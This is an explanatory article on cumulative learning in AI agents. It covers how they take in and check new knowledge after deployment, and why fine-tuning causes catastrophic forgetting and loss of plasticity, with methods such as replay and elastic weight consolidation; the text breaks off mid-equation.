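# Cumulative Learning in AI Agents: Learning After Deployment and Checking New Knowledge

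## What cumulative learning requires of an agent

Cumulative learning is an agent's ability to keep taking in new knowledge while it works, check that knowledge, and fit it to what the agent already knows, without losing anything of value. People do this from infancy. A toddler with a new toy may try it out at random, copy another child or follow a parent's instructions, and can build on the result the next day. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) contrasts this with current AI models, which "learn essentially nothing" once they are in use. If such a model does not suit its surroundings, human experts have to gather new data and rebuild it.

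### Networks, deployment and agents

Most current AI systems use neural networks. A neural network has layers of simple processing units. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The weights set how strongly one unit affects another, and they store what the network has learned. In a network that processes images, for example, the first layers may learn to detect edges and the deeper layers may learn to detect faces.

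Training sets the weights. Developers run examples through the network, measure the error in its output and adjust the weights so that the error shrinks. Dupoux and colleagues write the aim of one common form of training as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x_{\text{in}}),\, x_{\text{tar}}\big)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, and x is an example from the data 𝒟. The network f takes one part of the example, x_in, and predicts the other part, x_tar. For a language model, x_in is a stretch of text and x_tar is the word that follows. The function ℒ measures the error, and the best weights, θ*, are the ones with the lowest average error over 𝒟. The formula doesn't account for changes in the world after the developers have collected 𝒟.

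According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training a large model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, developers refine the model for its intended uses. They then combine it with other software and deploy it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual arrangement as a strict separation in which a model does not learn while it is talking to users. Developers do update models after release, by further training or by connecting them to databases of recent facts, but they decide what goes in and when.

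A deployed language model can use information that its training data lacked by reading it in the context window, which is all the text the model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's Claude documentation, compares the window to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the training data. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, another Anthropic guide, gives a limit of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the company's flagship models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Text in the window changes the model's answers without changing its weights. The text is lost when the session ends unless the surrounding software saves a note and inserts it into the next session.

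An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It typically consists of a model, tools (such as a web browser, a computer interface and a memory), and the code that connects them. So an agent could store what it learns in several places, not just the model's weights.

### The definition

In *Cumulative Learning?* (2019), Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues found no generally accepted definition of the term and proposed one. In the short version of their definition, a cumulative learner uses a unified body of knowledge to "continually and recursively integrate new information from many contexts" into that same body. They warn that this wording may oversimplify, but each part adds a requirement.

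"Unified" means that the learner's knowledge is connected across topics, so a fact about one supplier's returns policy can affect a decision about where to buy. "Continually" means that the learner does not depend on a special training period. "Recursively" means that the learner uses what it already knows to make sense of new information, then uses the result to make sense of whatever comes next. Because the information comes from many contexts, the learner has to recognise when a contract, an e-mail and a failed return concern the same thing.

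A learner in the physical world has limited time and memory, cannot be in several places at once, and cannot know in advance everything that will matter. It therefore has to build up knowledge in pieces, some of which will be wrong. Thórisson (2020), in *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning*, expects a learner's first knowledge of any new situation to be incomplete and very likely partly incorrect. So the learner has to be able to change its existing knowledge as well as add to it.

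Thórisson and colleagues treat unification as central: by default, an agent starts integrating new information with what it already knows, whether or not the two agree. They also insist that one coordinated system must perform all the functions of learning throughout its lifetime because, they argue, engineers cannot join mechanisms with incompatible theoretical foundations into a coherent whole. They present this claim as common knowledge in systems engineering and do not test it. It seems too strong as a general rule, since present-day agents combine a neural network with databases and ordinary programs and do useful work. It is harder to say whether such agents can also keep their knowledge unified.

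### An example: the supplier's return limit

Suppose an AI agent buys equipment for a company. One of its beliefs, meaning the stored statements it acts on, is that a certain supplier accepts returns within 30 days. Then it reads an email, apparently from the supplier, that gives the limit as 14 days. A cumulative learner must now do five things.

1. Notice the conflict. The e-mail need not mention the old limit. The agent has to retrieve the stored figure and recognise that both statements answer the same question.
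2. Check the claim. The e-mail could be a forgery, or the new limit could apply only to discounted goods or to another country. The agent may also have misread it. The supplier's published terms, the contract or a reply from the sales desk could settle the matter.
3. Replace the old belief. The agent should now act on 14 days. If the old limit still covers orders from before the change, the new entry needs a date.
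4. Adjust what depended on it. Say the agent schedules an inspection of each delivery 25 days after arrival. Goods that arrive on 1 March come up for inspection on 26 March. Under the old rule the company could return them until 31 March. Under the new one the last day is 15 March, so the inspection comes 11 days too late. An agent that corrects the figure and leaves the schedule alone will give the right answer when somebody asks about the policy, and the company will still be stuck with faulty goods.
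5. Leave the rest intact. The supplier's prices have not changed. Neither has its 30-day deadline for paying invoices, nor the 30-day return limit at other suppliers, even though the same number appears in all of these entries.

### Memory management

Thórisson and colleagues divide cumulative learning into dimensions along which learners can differ. They say there are fourteen but list fifteen: six for memory management, four for timing and five for generality. The exact count matters little because the dimensions overlap, as they acknowledge, and separating them properly would take a theory of learning that nobody has. The dimensions are also matters of degree, so a system can do well on some and badly on others.

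The six dimensions of memory management are:

- Storage: keeping the relevant parts of experience. The agent needs the new limit and the date it takes effect, and can do without the e-mail's greeting.
- Remembrance: bringing the relevant knowledge to bear on a task. A correct return limit is useless if the agent does not retrieve it when goods arrive.
- Forgettance (the paper's word): removing the least relevant and least necessary knowledge, if there is a need to.
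- Compression: cleaning up knowledge in ways that improve the learner. If eight suppliers all accept returns for 14 days, one general rule takes up less room than eight entries and also gives a first guess about a ninth supplier.
- Old-new unification: integrating new information with existing knowledge so that the whole becomes more coherent and more economical.
- Defeasibility: replacing knowledge with something more correct, more useful or more detailed.

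Cumulative learning also requires forgetting, because memory is finite and a growing store takes longer and longer to process. A system that never forgets will eventually break down or need a person to step in. NARS, a reasoning system by one of the paper's authors, can either lower an item's priority, which saves time, or delete it, which saves space. An agent must still avoid catastrophic forgetting, where learning a new task wipes out critical parts of old ones.

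The checking step in the supplier example has no dimension of its own. Defeasibility requires replacing less correct knowledge with more correct knowledge, which assumes that the learner can tell which is more correct. The paper addresses this briefly elsewhere. Its ideal learner describes "measurable, verifiable entities", and a learner that works across domains also models how good its sources are. Thorisson (2021) connects cumulative learning with full autonomy in acquiring knowledge, and an agent that needs a person to confirm every new claim lacks that autonomy. But none of this is a procedure for deciding whether the e-mail is true. That procedure has to come from outside the paper, and without it, unification would spread a false claim through the agent's other beliefs.

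### Timing

The timing dimensions cover how many things a learner can learn at once, how many it can learn in sequence, how often it takes in information, and how often it unifies that information. The same agent can do the last two at different rates. It might save the supplier's e-mail within a second but reconcile its records only at night, so until then it holds two return limits. According to a footnote in the paper, unification has to happen often relative to the learner's lifetime, or the learning hardly deserves to be called cumulative.

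A learner at the low end of the timing scale learns once and then applies what it learned. The paper's example is artificial neural networks. Developers usually run them this way, but that does not show that they have to be run this way.

At the high end, learning never switches off. The paper also describes a scale of incrementality, which depends on how much old data the learner may consult when something new arrives. In the strictest case, the learner updates its model m using only the current model and the newest item d:

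$$m_{t+1} = U(m_t, d_t)$$

where U is the learning procedure. Batch learning is the opposite extreme and uses all the data, d₁ to d_t, every time. Many methods fall in between and revisit part of the old data. For the purchasing agent the strict case is demanding. It cannot reread last year's correspondence to find out why inspections take place on day 25. If its model does not already record that the schedule depends on the return limit, the connection is lost.

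### Generality

The generality dimensions run from "one" to "any". A flexible learner accepts many kinds of data and draws on many kinds of existing knowledge. It applies knowledge acquired for one purpose to others, and it uses what it knows to get better at learning. The last dimension, inverse defeasibility, is the ability to improve existing knowledge with new information. A learner ranks higher if it can do this with less directly related information. For instance, a good learner would recheck a supplier's terms after news that a larger firm had bought the supplier, even if the news didn't mention returns.

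A general learner also has to cope without clear boundaries between tasks. Thórisson and colleagues ask whether playing tennis against Roger Federer is a different task from playing against Rafael Nadal, and raise the same question about doubles and squash. Many machine-learning researchers avoid this problem by telling the learner when a new task begins. A purchasing agent gets no such signal, so it has to work out whether what it knows about returning laptops also applies to returning chairs.

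### How it differs from related kinds of learning

Several established fields study parts of this ability. Multi-task learning trains one system on several related tasks together, so that each benefits from what they have in common. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) points out that this requires all the data at training time and that the model does not adapt after deployment. An agent trained this way might handle orders, returns and invoices very well but still have no way to learn the new limit.

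Transfer learning uses knowledge from a source task to do better on a target task. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) explains that researchers judge the result on the target task alone. Forgetting therefore does not count against a method. If the purchasing agent became excellent at dealing with a new supplier but lost everything it knew about the old one, its score would not suffer.

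Online learning updates a model from a stream of data, item by item. *Continual Lifelong Learning in Natural Language Processing* (2020) says that it does not retain earlier knowledge, use new learning to improve performance on old tasks, or handle more than one task or domain. *A continual learning survey* (2019) says that online learning assumes independent samples from one unchanging distribution, but Thórisson and colleagues say that it drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. A reader therefore cannot tell from the label "online learning" alone whether a method can cope with a supplier that changes its terms.

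Continual learning comes closest. It deals with a sequence of tasks or experiences and tries to preserve the old while adding the new. NeurIPS's *Continual Learning*, a workshop description from one of the main machine-learning conferences, lists what researchers want from such a system:

- learning at every moment, without clear task boundaries
- transfer between old and new tasks, in both directions
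- resistance to catastrophic forgetting
- a bounded size
- no direct access to past tasks, though the system may remember a limited amount

The list is described as incomplete, with some aims in conflict because a model of fixed size cannot keep everything. It does not require an agent to check whether new information is true, or to merge it with the old into a more coherent whole. Practice also fell short of the aim of learning at every moment. *Online Learning* (2018) notes that most continual-learning studies still trained on each task as a batch.

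Lifelong learning is largely another name for the same research, with more emphasis on using accumulated knowledge to learn the next task. Thórisson and colleagues object that "lifelong" does not have to mean "always on", because many of these systems finish learning one task before they start another. "Cumulative learning" has also been used in this narrower sense. *Cumulative Learning*, an earlier paper on agents with a lifetime, used the term to mean accumulating knowledge and applying it to new tasks, with no mention of correcting that knowledge.

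*Learning & Knowledge* (2023), a set of lecture notes from CADIA, Thórisson's research centre at Reykjavik University, goes further and argues that cumulative learning subsumes most of these fields. Its weakest argument is that a learner that integrates new information in small, frequent steps will expose inconsistencies early and is very unlikely to forget catastrophically. This is plausible when knowledge is stored as separate statements, because the agent can edit one at a time. But according to the NeurIPS description, neural networks fit recent data and forget the rest when the data drifts or arrives unshuffled. Small steps don't prevent this if each one changes weights that other knowledge depends on.

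### Persistent updates during deployment

Recent discussion of language-model agents often uses a much looser standard. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, counts an agent as a continual learner if it "undergoes persistent updates during deployment". The updates can change the weights, the context window, a memory bank, the tools or the scaffold (the program that calls the model). The series counts an agent as an *effective* continual learner to the extent that it updates constantly, efficiently gains useful knowledge and abilities, and does not catastrophically forget what it could do before.

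By this standard, some learning during deployment already exists. The posts give the example of instruction files in which coding agents keep insights for later sessions. Dupoux and colleagues say that deployed models learn essentially nothing, but they and the posts differ mostly over what counts as the learner. A deployed model's weights normally stay the same, while the larger system around the model can save a note and use it the next day. The posts still call current models very weak continual learners.

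The supplier example shows how much less the looser standard requires than cumulative learning does. Suppose the purchasing agent adds "Returns now 14 days" to its notes file. The line is still there in the next session, so the agent has undergone a persistent update and has learned in the loose sense. But the old line may also still be there, the inspections may still be set for day 25, and nobody has checked the e-mail, so it is not certain that the agent has completed any of the five steps.

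### What the definition leaves open

Thórisson and colleagues' requirements come partly from their definition of cumulative learning and partly from the kind of system they prefer to build. The definition and the account around it require an agent to keep a single body of knowledge, steadily integrate what it learns from many contexts, replace worse knowledge with better, and learn new things without wrecking old skills. The agent does not have to store knowledge in any particular way. The researchers say they focus mainly on characteristics that an observer can measure from outside, and less on methods.

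The paper's conclusion is less neutral. It includes the advantages of knowledge made up of fine-grained explicit models among the reasons why cumulative learning matters. An explicit model here is a small separate statement, such as "this supplier refuses goods after 14 days", which the learner can inspect, compare with others and change. This design is attractive for the return-limit problem because the agent can find the entry it has to edit. NARS and AERA, the two systems that the paper presents as steps in the right direction, also use this design, and the paper's authors helped to develop both.

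Related work shows that this is a choice. *Cumulative Learning With Causal Relational Models* (Thórisson and Talbot, 2018) presents models of cause and effect as one working mechanism for cumulative learning. Thórisson later listed the main elements of the approach as hypotheses that learning is organised around causal relations, starts from observed correlations, and uses fine-grained models and many small steps of reasoning. These hypotheses may be right, but a neural network does not fail the definition merely because its knowledge is stored in millions of weights that nobody can read. The test is whether, after the supplier changes its terms, the network moves the inspection to before day 14 and keeps the invoice deadline at day 30.

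## Why training a network on new material damages what it knew

In the supplier example, the hardest part for a neural network may be keeping the other facts unchanged. Many of the same weights help produce both the return limit and the invoice deadline, so training that corrects one can change the other.

### Gradient descent on shared weights

Developers train networks by gradient descent. For each weight, the training program works out how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. These slopes together form the gradient. The program then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the error:

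$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here ∇ℒ is the gradient, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step many times, usually with a small batch of examples each time. Only the examples in the batch affect the gradient.

A model with two weights is enough to show the damage. The model computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights are 1. It has already learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2, since 1 + 1 = 2. In a new example, the input (1, 0) should give 0, but the model gives 1.

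If the error is half the squared difference between the model's answer y and the target t, the slope for each weight is (y − t) times that weight's input. The slope is (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 for w₁ and (1 − 0) × 0 = 0 for w₂, so only w₁ changes. With a learning rate of 0.5, w₁ falls to 0.5, then 0.25, and continues towards 0.

| Weights | Answer to old input (should be 2) | Answer to new input (should be 0) |
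|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), before the new training | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1), after training on the new input | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 2), never reached | 2 | 0 |

The weights (0, 2) would have satisfied both examples. Training on the new example did not reach them because w₂ has no effect on the new answer and so was left unchanged. A lower learning rate would only have made the model reach (0, 1) more slowly.

One step on the new example changes the old answer by

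$$\Delta y_{\text{old}} = -\eta\,(y_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{new}})\,(x_{\text{new}} \cdot x_{\text{old}})$$

The last factor measures how much the two inputs overlap. Here it is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. If the old input had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and the old answer would not have changed. Roughly the same formula holds for small steps in a deep network, with the gradients of the two outputs in place of the two inputs. Overlap also lets a network generalise, so training on one supplier can improve its answers about similar ones. A network with no overlap would avoid the damage but could not generalise in this way.

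### Why shuffled data hides the problem

Suppose the program alternates between the two examples, starting with the new one. After one round the weights are (0.75, 1.25), and after ten rounds they are about (0.06, 1.94), close to the joint solution. Each step on the new example still makes the old answer less accurate, but the next step, on the old example, corrects it.

Developers get the same effect by shuffling their training data. Facts about chemistry, French and football arrive mixed together, so a later batch can restore what an earlier one damaged. An agent at work gets its experience in the order events happen. It may see 30-day limits for a year and then only 14-day limits, with no more 30-day examples to undo the damage.

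In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to add numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, and finally to add modulo 1000. Each time the model learned a new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. Mixing examples of the old tasks into the training eliminated the forgetting.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. Most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) lists later reports of it in image classification, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and language models.

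Researchers often describe the problem as a stability–plasticity dilemma. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) defines stability as maintaining performance on earlier tasks and plasticity as the ability to learn from new data. A network whose weights never change is perfectly stable but cannot learn anything new.

Marek and colleagues doubt that stability and plasticity always conflict. They think it depends on whether the training objective includes anything about the old data and whether the model has the capacity to learn more. The two-weight model supports their view, since (0, 2) is both stable and plastic. The model can also run out of capacity. With a third example, the input (0, 1) with target 1, no pair of weights satisfies all three, because the first two require w₂ = 2 and the third requires w₂ = 1.

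Real models have the same limit. Marek and colleagues compared two versions of a small model, one trained on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. They then trained both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. The lightly trained version improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other. So part of the problem comes from the order of the training data, which developers can change, but no training schedule can remove the part that comes from finite capacity.

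### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose the ability to learn. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) distinguishes this loss of plasticity, which prevents a network from acquiring new knowledge, from forgetting, which erases old knowledge. An agent that forgets might lose the invoice deadline when it learns the return limit, while an agent that loses plasticity would find each new limit harder to learn than the last.

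The best-known demonstration comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which paired up the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, to make a long series of tasks. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task the network trained on 1,200 images and was tested on 200 others. The tasks did not get harder, so falling scores would mean that the network was learning less well. On early tasks the networks got up to 88% right. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers to learn features with, and some did worse.

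In a second experiment, the team started a network on five classes of images and added five more at a time until it had 100. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting could not explain this result, because the team kept training the network on all the old classes.

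In a third experiment, a simulated ant-like robot had to learn to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million time steps. A standard learning algorithm did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. It failed even when the friction stayed the same. Performance rose for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every attempt. The data it learned from still kept changing because its own behaviour kept changing.

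Many units in these networks had become dormant, meaning almost never active, and others had become near-copies of one another. Dohare and colleagues conclude that the problem is "not intrinsic to deep learning", because networks stayed plastic when the training procedure kept adding fresh randomness to them. However, networks trained with standard methods lost plasticity under a wide range of settings.

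### What causes it, and whether large models escape

Later work has proposed several causes. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) connects the loss to growing weights, which make each training step less effective. Many networks rescale their internal signals, so a step's effect depends on how much it changes the weights relative to their size. If the weights have grown tenfold, a step of the same length has about a tenth of the relative effect. *FIRE* (2026) lists other warning signs, including dormant units and a collapse in the variety of features the network computes. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* explains mathematically why such states last. Early tasks can drive the weights into regions that gradient descent does not leave. For example, two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so ordinary training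 keeps them identical.

None of these explanations is generally accepted. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured several of the proposed causes in language models and found that none reliably tracked the decline in learning. In a model with 53 million weights, the average weight grew during a period when learning improved, while in one with 106 million, it shrank for twelve rounds of training as learning got worse. The 12-million-weight model had some of the worst declines, yet its share of dormant units did not keep rising.

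Their main experiment tested whether size protects a model. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights (not counting those that only represent the vocabulary) on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then started again with the first language. After every round they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, measured how quickly its error fell, and then discarded the copy.

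All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The smallest ones declined right after the first round, and the 83-million-weight model only after the seventh. The largest first got better at learning Vietnamese, by more than 1.5%, presumably because practice with other languages helped. The team fitted a formula for the point at which decline begins:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

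P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the number of weights delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8. The formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion weights, and about 9 trillion tokens for a model with 7 billion.

These last two figures go well beyond the models in the experiment. They fit an earlier study by Springer and others, in which billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, while 7-billion-weight models showed no consistent decline after the same amount. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe the effect as relatively small, and differences between the languages often obscured it. Their experiment shows that scale delays the decline, but much larger models would have to be tested to support their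 stronger conclusion that loss of plasticity is a fundamental property of neural network training.

It is also unclear how much sudden switches between tasks contribute to the loss of plasticity. According to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), earlier research assumed abrupt changes, and the loss shrinks when the data change gradually. That is encouraging for an agent whose work changes slowly, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that three small models lost plasticity even when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, where shuffling hides forgetting.

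### How much language models forget

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a narrower set of data. It is the most direct way to put new knowledge into a language model's weights. Estimates of how much it damages the model's earlier knowledge vary widely.

One reason is that average scores conceal losses. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly before fine-tuning and 70 afterwards. It may have lost 15 answers and gained 5. For an agent, a newly learned date does not make up for a lost payment deadline. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count forgetting question by question. They also subtract the losses that lucky guessing would produce. If a is the share of correct answers and each question has k options, that share is

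$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{before}}}{k - 1}\,(1 - a_{\text{after}})$$

With four options, the example gives (0.2 ÷ 3) × 0.3 = 0.02. So about 2 of the 15 lost answers probably never reflected knowledge, which leaves 13.

The team applied this measure to almost 30 combinations of models and training methods that developers use in practice. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, well below what much of the earlier literature had reported. Models lost more knowledge of culture than of most other areas, while they often improved at mathematics. Models trained narrowly on programming problems forgot a lot, although some of the measured loss occurred because they put their answers inside computer code, where the scoring program could not find them.

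Training settings explain part of the disagreement between studies. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, to choose the right software tools for a task. The settings that produced the best score on the new task caused catastrophic forgetting. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on its older abilities. Researchers who chose settings by the new task alone would have picked those that caused the forgetting, and might have blamed it on fine-tuning in general.

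Careful settings did not remove the conflict everywhere. When the same model learned to answer questions from the American bar exam, the best compromise with ordinary fine-tuning gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 points of older ability. Joshi and colleagues do not explain why the learning rate matters so much. They checked whether the distance the weights had moved could serve as a warning sign, but found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. Perhaps the direction of the movement matters more than the distance.

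### New facts that spill into other answers

Fine-tuning can also make a model repeat details of a new fact where they do not belong. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes a model that learned the false statement that mammals appeared 79 million years ago. Afterwards, the model also answered 79 when asked how fast mammals ran and how far they travelled.

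Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied this on a larger scale at Google DeepMind. They wrote 1,320 short texts with the help of a language model, each containing one of twelve keywords, such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "electrician". They inserted one text at a time into the training of a language model, as one of eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive steps. Then they gave the model unrelated prompts on the same theme and compared the probability of the keyword before and after:

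$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{unrelated prompt})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{unrelated prompt})}\right]$$

A score of 1 means that the keyword has become no more likely on average in contexts where it doesn't belong, and a score of 100 means that it has become a hundred times more likely. One text associated the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model described polluted water as often muddy brown, "but it can also be vermilion". It also used the word to describe sand and human skin, but used it far less often when prompted about jobs or countries.

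The best predictor of the spill was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in its original text before training. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand tended to spread, while those above it spread very little. That threshold is about 10 bits of surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability. The pattern held for three families of models. Surprise may not be the whole explanation, though, since in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* randomly jumbled facts spilled less than coherent false ones.

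This is a problem for cumulative learning, because an agent often gains most from information it did not expect. If the purchasing agent's model learned the supplier's new limit through a few dozen training steps, "14 days" might appear in its answers about other suppliers or about invoices. These errors would not be forgetting in the usual sense, but they would mean the training had damaged the model's other knowledge.

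### Erased or only harder to reach

When a model stops giving a correct answer, the knowledge may still be in its weights. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested this with invented people, so they knew exactly what the model could have learned. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 of these people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

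To measure how much the model still knew about the original people, they retrained it briefly on questions about half of them and tested it on the other half. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so correct answers had to come from what the model already knew. When they retrained the model after its first 150 steps on the new people, accuracy returned to nearly 100%. When they retrained it after all the training on the new people, accuracy still returned to 96%. The model had therefore kept nearly all its knowledge of the original people and had mostly lost its way of answering questions about them.

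Palit and colleagues explain how a few steps can hide so much. They model each fact as a link from a key, roughly the subject and the question, to an answer. All keys have something in common, because questions of the same kind use similar wording:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The vector μ is the shared part, eᵢ is specific to fact i, and α sets the balance between them. The overlap between two different keys, which caused the damage in the two-weight model, is approximately α. If α is 0.5, a training step on one new fact moves the network's internal state for every old fact about half as far as it moves the state for the new one.

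When the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary and some of the old answers come from another, early training shifts every internal state towards the new answers. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the new answers now score higher than the old ones. This shift can later reverse. The network rescales each state to a fixed size, so a large shared shift leaves little room for the part that identifies a particular fact. Once the network begins to learn the new facts individually, the shift interferes with this learning, and further training removes it. The network then gives old answers again without training on any old examples. Meanwhile, small changes to how individual facts are represented accumulate and cause a slow loss that does not reverse.

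The team found the same collapse and partial recovery in OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text, after it learned facts about invented people. When they taught it the manufacturers of real products instead, the old facts did not recover. The kind of product partly predicts the kind of manufacturer, so the shared push stayed useful and training never reversed it. Even then, removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that the facts were still there, although it comes from one model and a special choice of old and new facts.

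Knowledge that a network no longer shows in its output can still be lost as training continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French and then on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French long before step 100 of the English-only training, but for a while it could recover the language at once when French text returned. After about 100 steps, its internal representation of French began to break down, and relearning became much harder.

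In a related experiment with an artificial grammar, the two processes occurred much further apart in time and responded differently to the learning rate, η. The outputs changed because many steps pushed the weights in the same direction, moving them a distance proportional to ηt after t steps. The representations decayed because random variation between batches accumulated. Random steps partly cancel, so this distance grew only as η√t. Halving the learning rate therefore doubled the time until the model suppressed the old outputs, but quadrupled the time until it lost the representations behind them.

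The purchasing agent will pay late whether its knowledge of the deadline is hidden or erased, but the repair differs. A short refresher can restore hidden knowledge, while erased knowledge has to be learned again from the original source. A test score from a single moment doesn't show which kind of loss has occurred. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the loss in their runs appeared when models had to write out answers, and that multiple-choice scores fell less. This is consistent with some of the knowledge having survived, but they did not test the same knowledge in both formats.

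### Do larger models forget less?

In many measurements, larger models forget less than smaller ones, as one might expect given that they have more weights to store information. Harmon and colleagues usually found somewhat less forgetting in larger models, and in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), the version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights lost much less than the version with half a billion.

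*CapTrack* (2026) grouped models from several families by size and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most abilities. A 2025 study by Yun Luo and others, which Harmon and colleagues summarise, found that forgetting grew worse as models got larger.

Models of different sizes in the same family may also differ in how much text they were trained on per weight, and the same fine-tuning settings may suit one size better than another. Marek and colleagues controlled for some of these differences by training models of different sizes until they predicted text equally well, then fine-tuning them to the same target. The larger models still forgot less. A small model has to use more of its capacity to reach the same performance, which leaves less room for anything new. If spare capacity is what protects a model, a large model trained on enough text could lose its advantage.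 Whether the training included old material mattered more than size did.

Careless training can also damage larger models. Joshi and colleagues repeated their experiments on a model with 14 billion weights, twice the size of the first, and the wrong settings still caused catastrophic forgetting.

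## Updating a network's weights with less forgetting

In the two-weight model, training on the new example alone ended at (0, 1), even though (0, 2) would have satisfied both examples. The new example contained no information showing that w₂ should increase. Researchers have tried several ways to supply that information, and the most direct is to keep the old examples.

### Replaying old data

Replay means storing earlier training data and mixing it into every later round. The gradient then reflects both old and new examples, as when developers shuffle their data. With replay, the two-weight model reaches (0, 2). Training can still change any weight, and developers don't have to work out which weights matter.

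Rehearsal takes more training as the agent learns more. Suppose the purchasing agent learns 1,000 facts a month and also rehearses every earlier fact once a month. In its first year it trains on 12,000 new facts and performs 66,000 rehearsals. Over five years it trains on 60,000 new facts and performs about 1.8 million rehearsals. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the amount of stored data has to grow with the number of tasks. The agent could rehearse only a sample of earlier facts each month, but then a rare fact, such as one supplier's invoice deadline, might not come up for months.

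Replay is more complicated for language models. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that these models go through many rounds of training, so replay has to preserve both general knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. Han, Song and Park (2026) note in *A Deafening Silence* that the old data often isn't available at all. A company that adapts a downloaded model seldom has the text its developers trained it on.

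A model can produce its own substitute for stored data from earlier tasks. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes LAMOL, a method in which a language model writes imitation examples of its earlier tasks and trains on them alongside the new ones. Another method, Learning without Forgetting, trains the updated model to preserve the old model's predictions on the new data. Using the model's own outputs saves storage, but it also trains the model on its own mistakes.

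### Penalties on changing important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, proposed storing a summary of the old task instead of its data. They called the method elastic weight consolidation (EWC). When the network has finished task A, the training program records the value of each weight, a_i. It also estimates the weight's importance, F_i, from how strongly the network's outputs on task A respond to small changes in it. Training on task B then minimises

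$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - a_i)^2$$

Here ℒ_new is the error on task B, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The sum acts like springs that pull the weights back toward their old values, with the stiffest springs on the most important weights. The method stores two extra numbers per weight.

In the two-weight model, the error on the old example is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The importance of a weight is the curvature (second derivative) of this error, which is 1 for both weights. With λ = 1, training minimises

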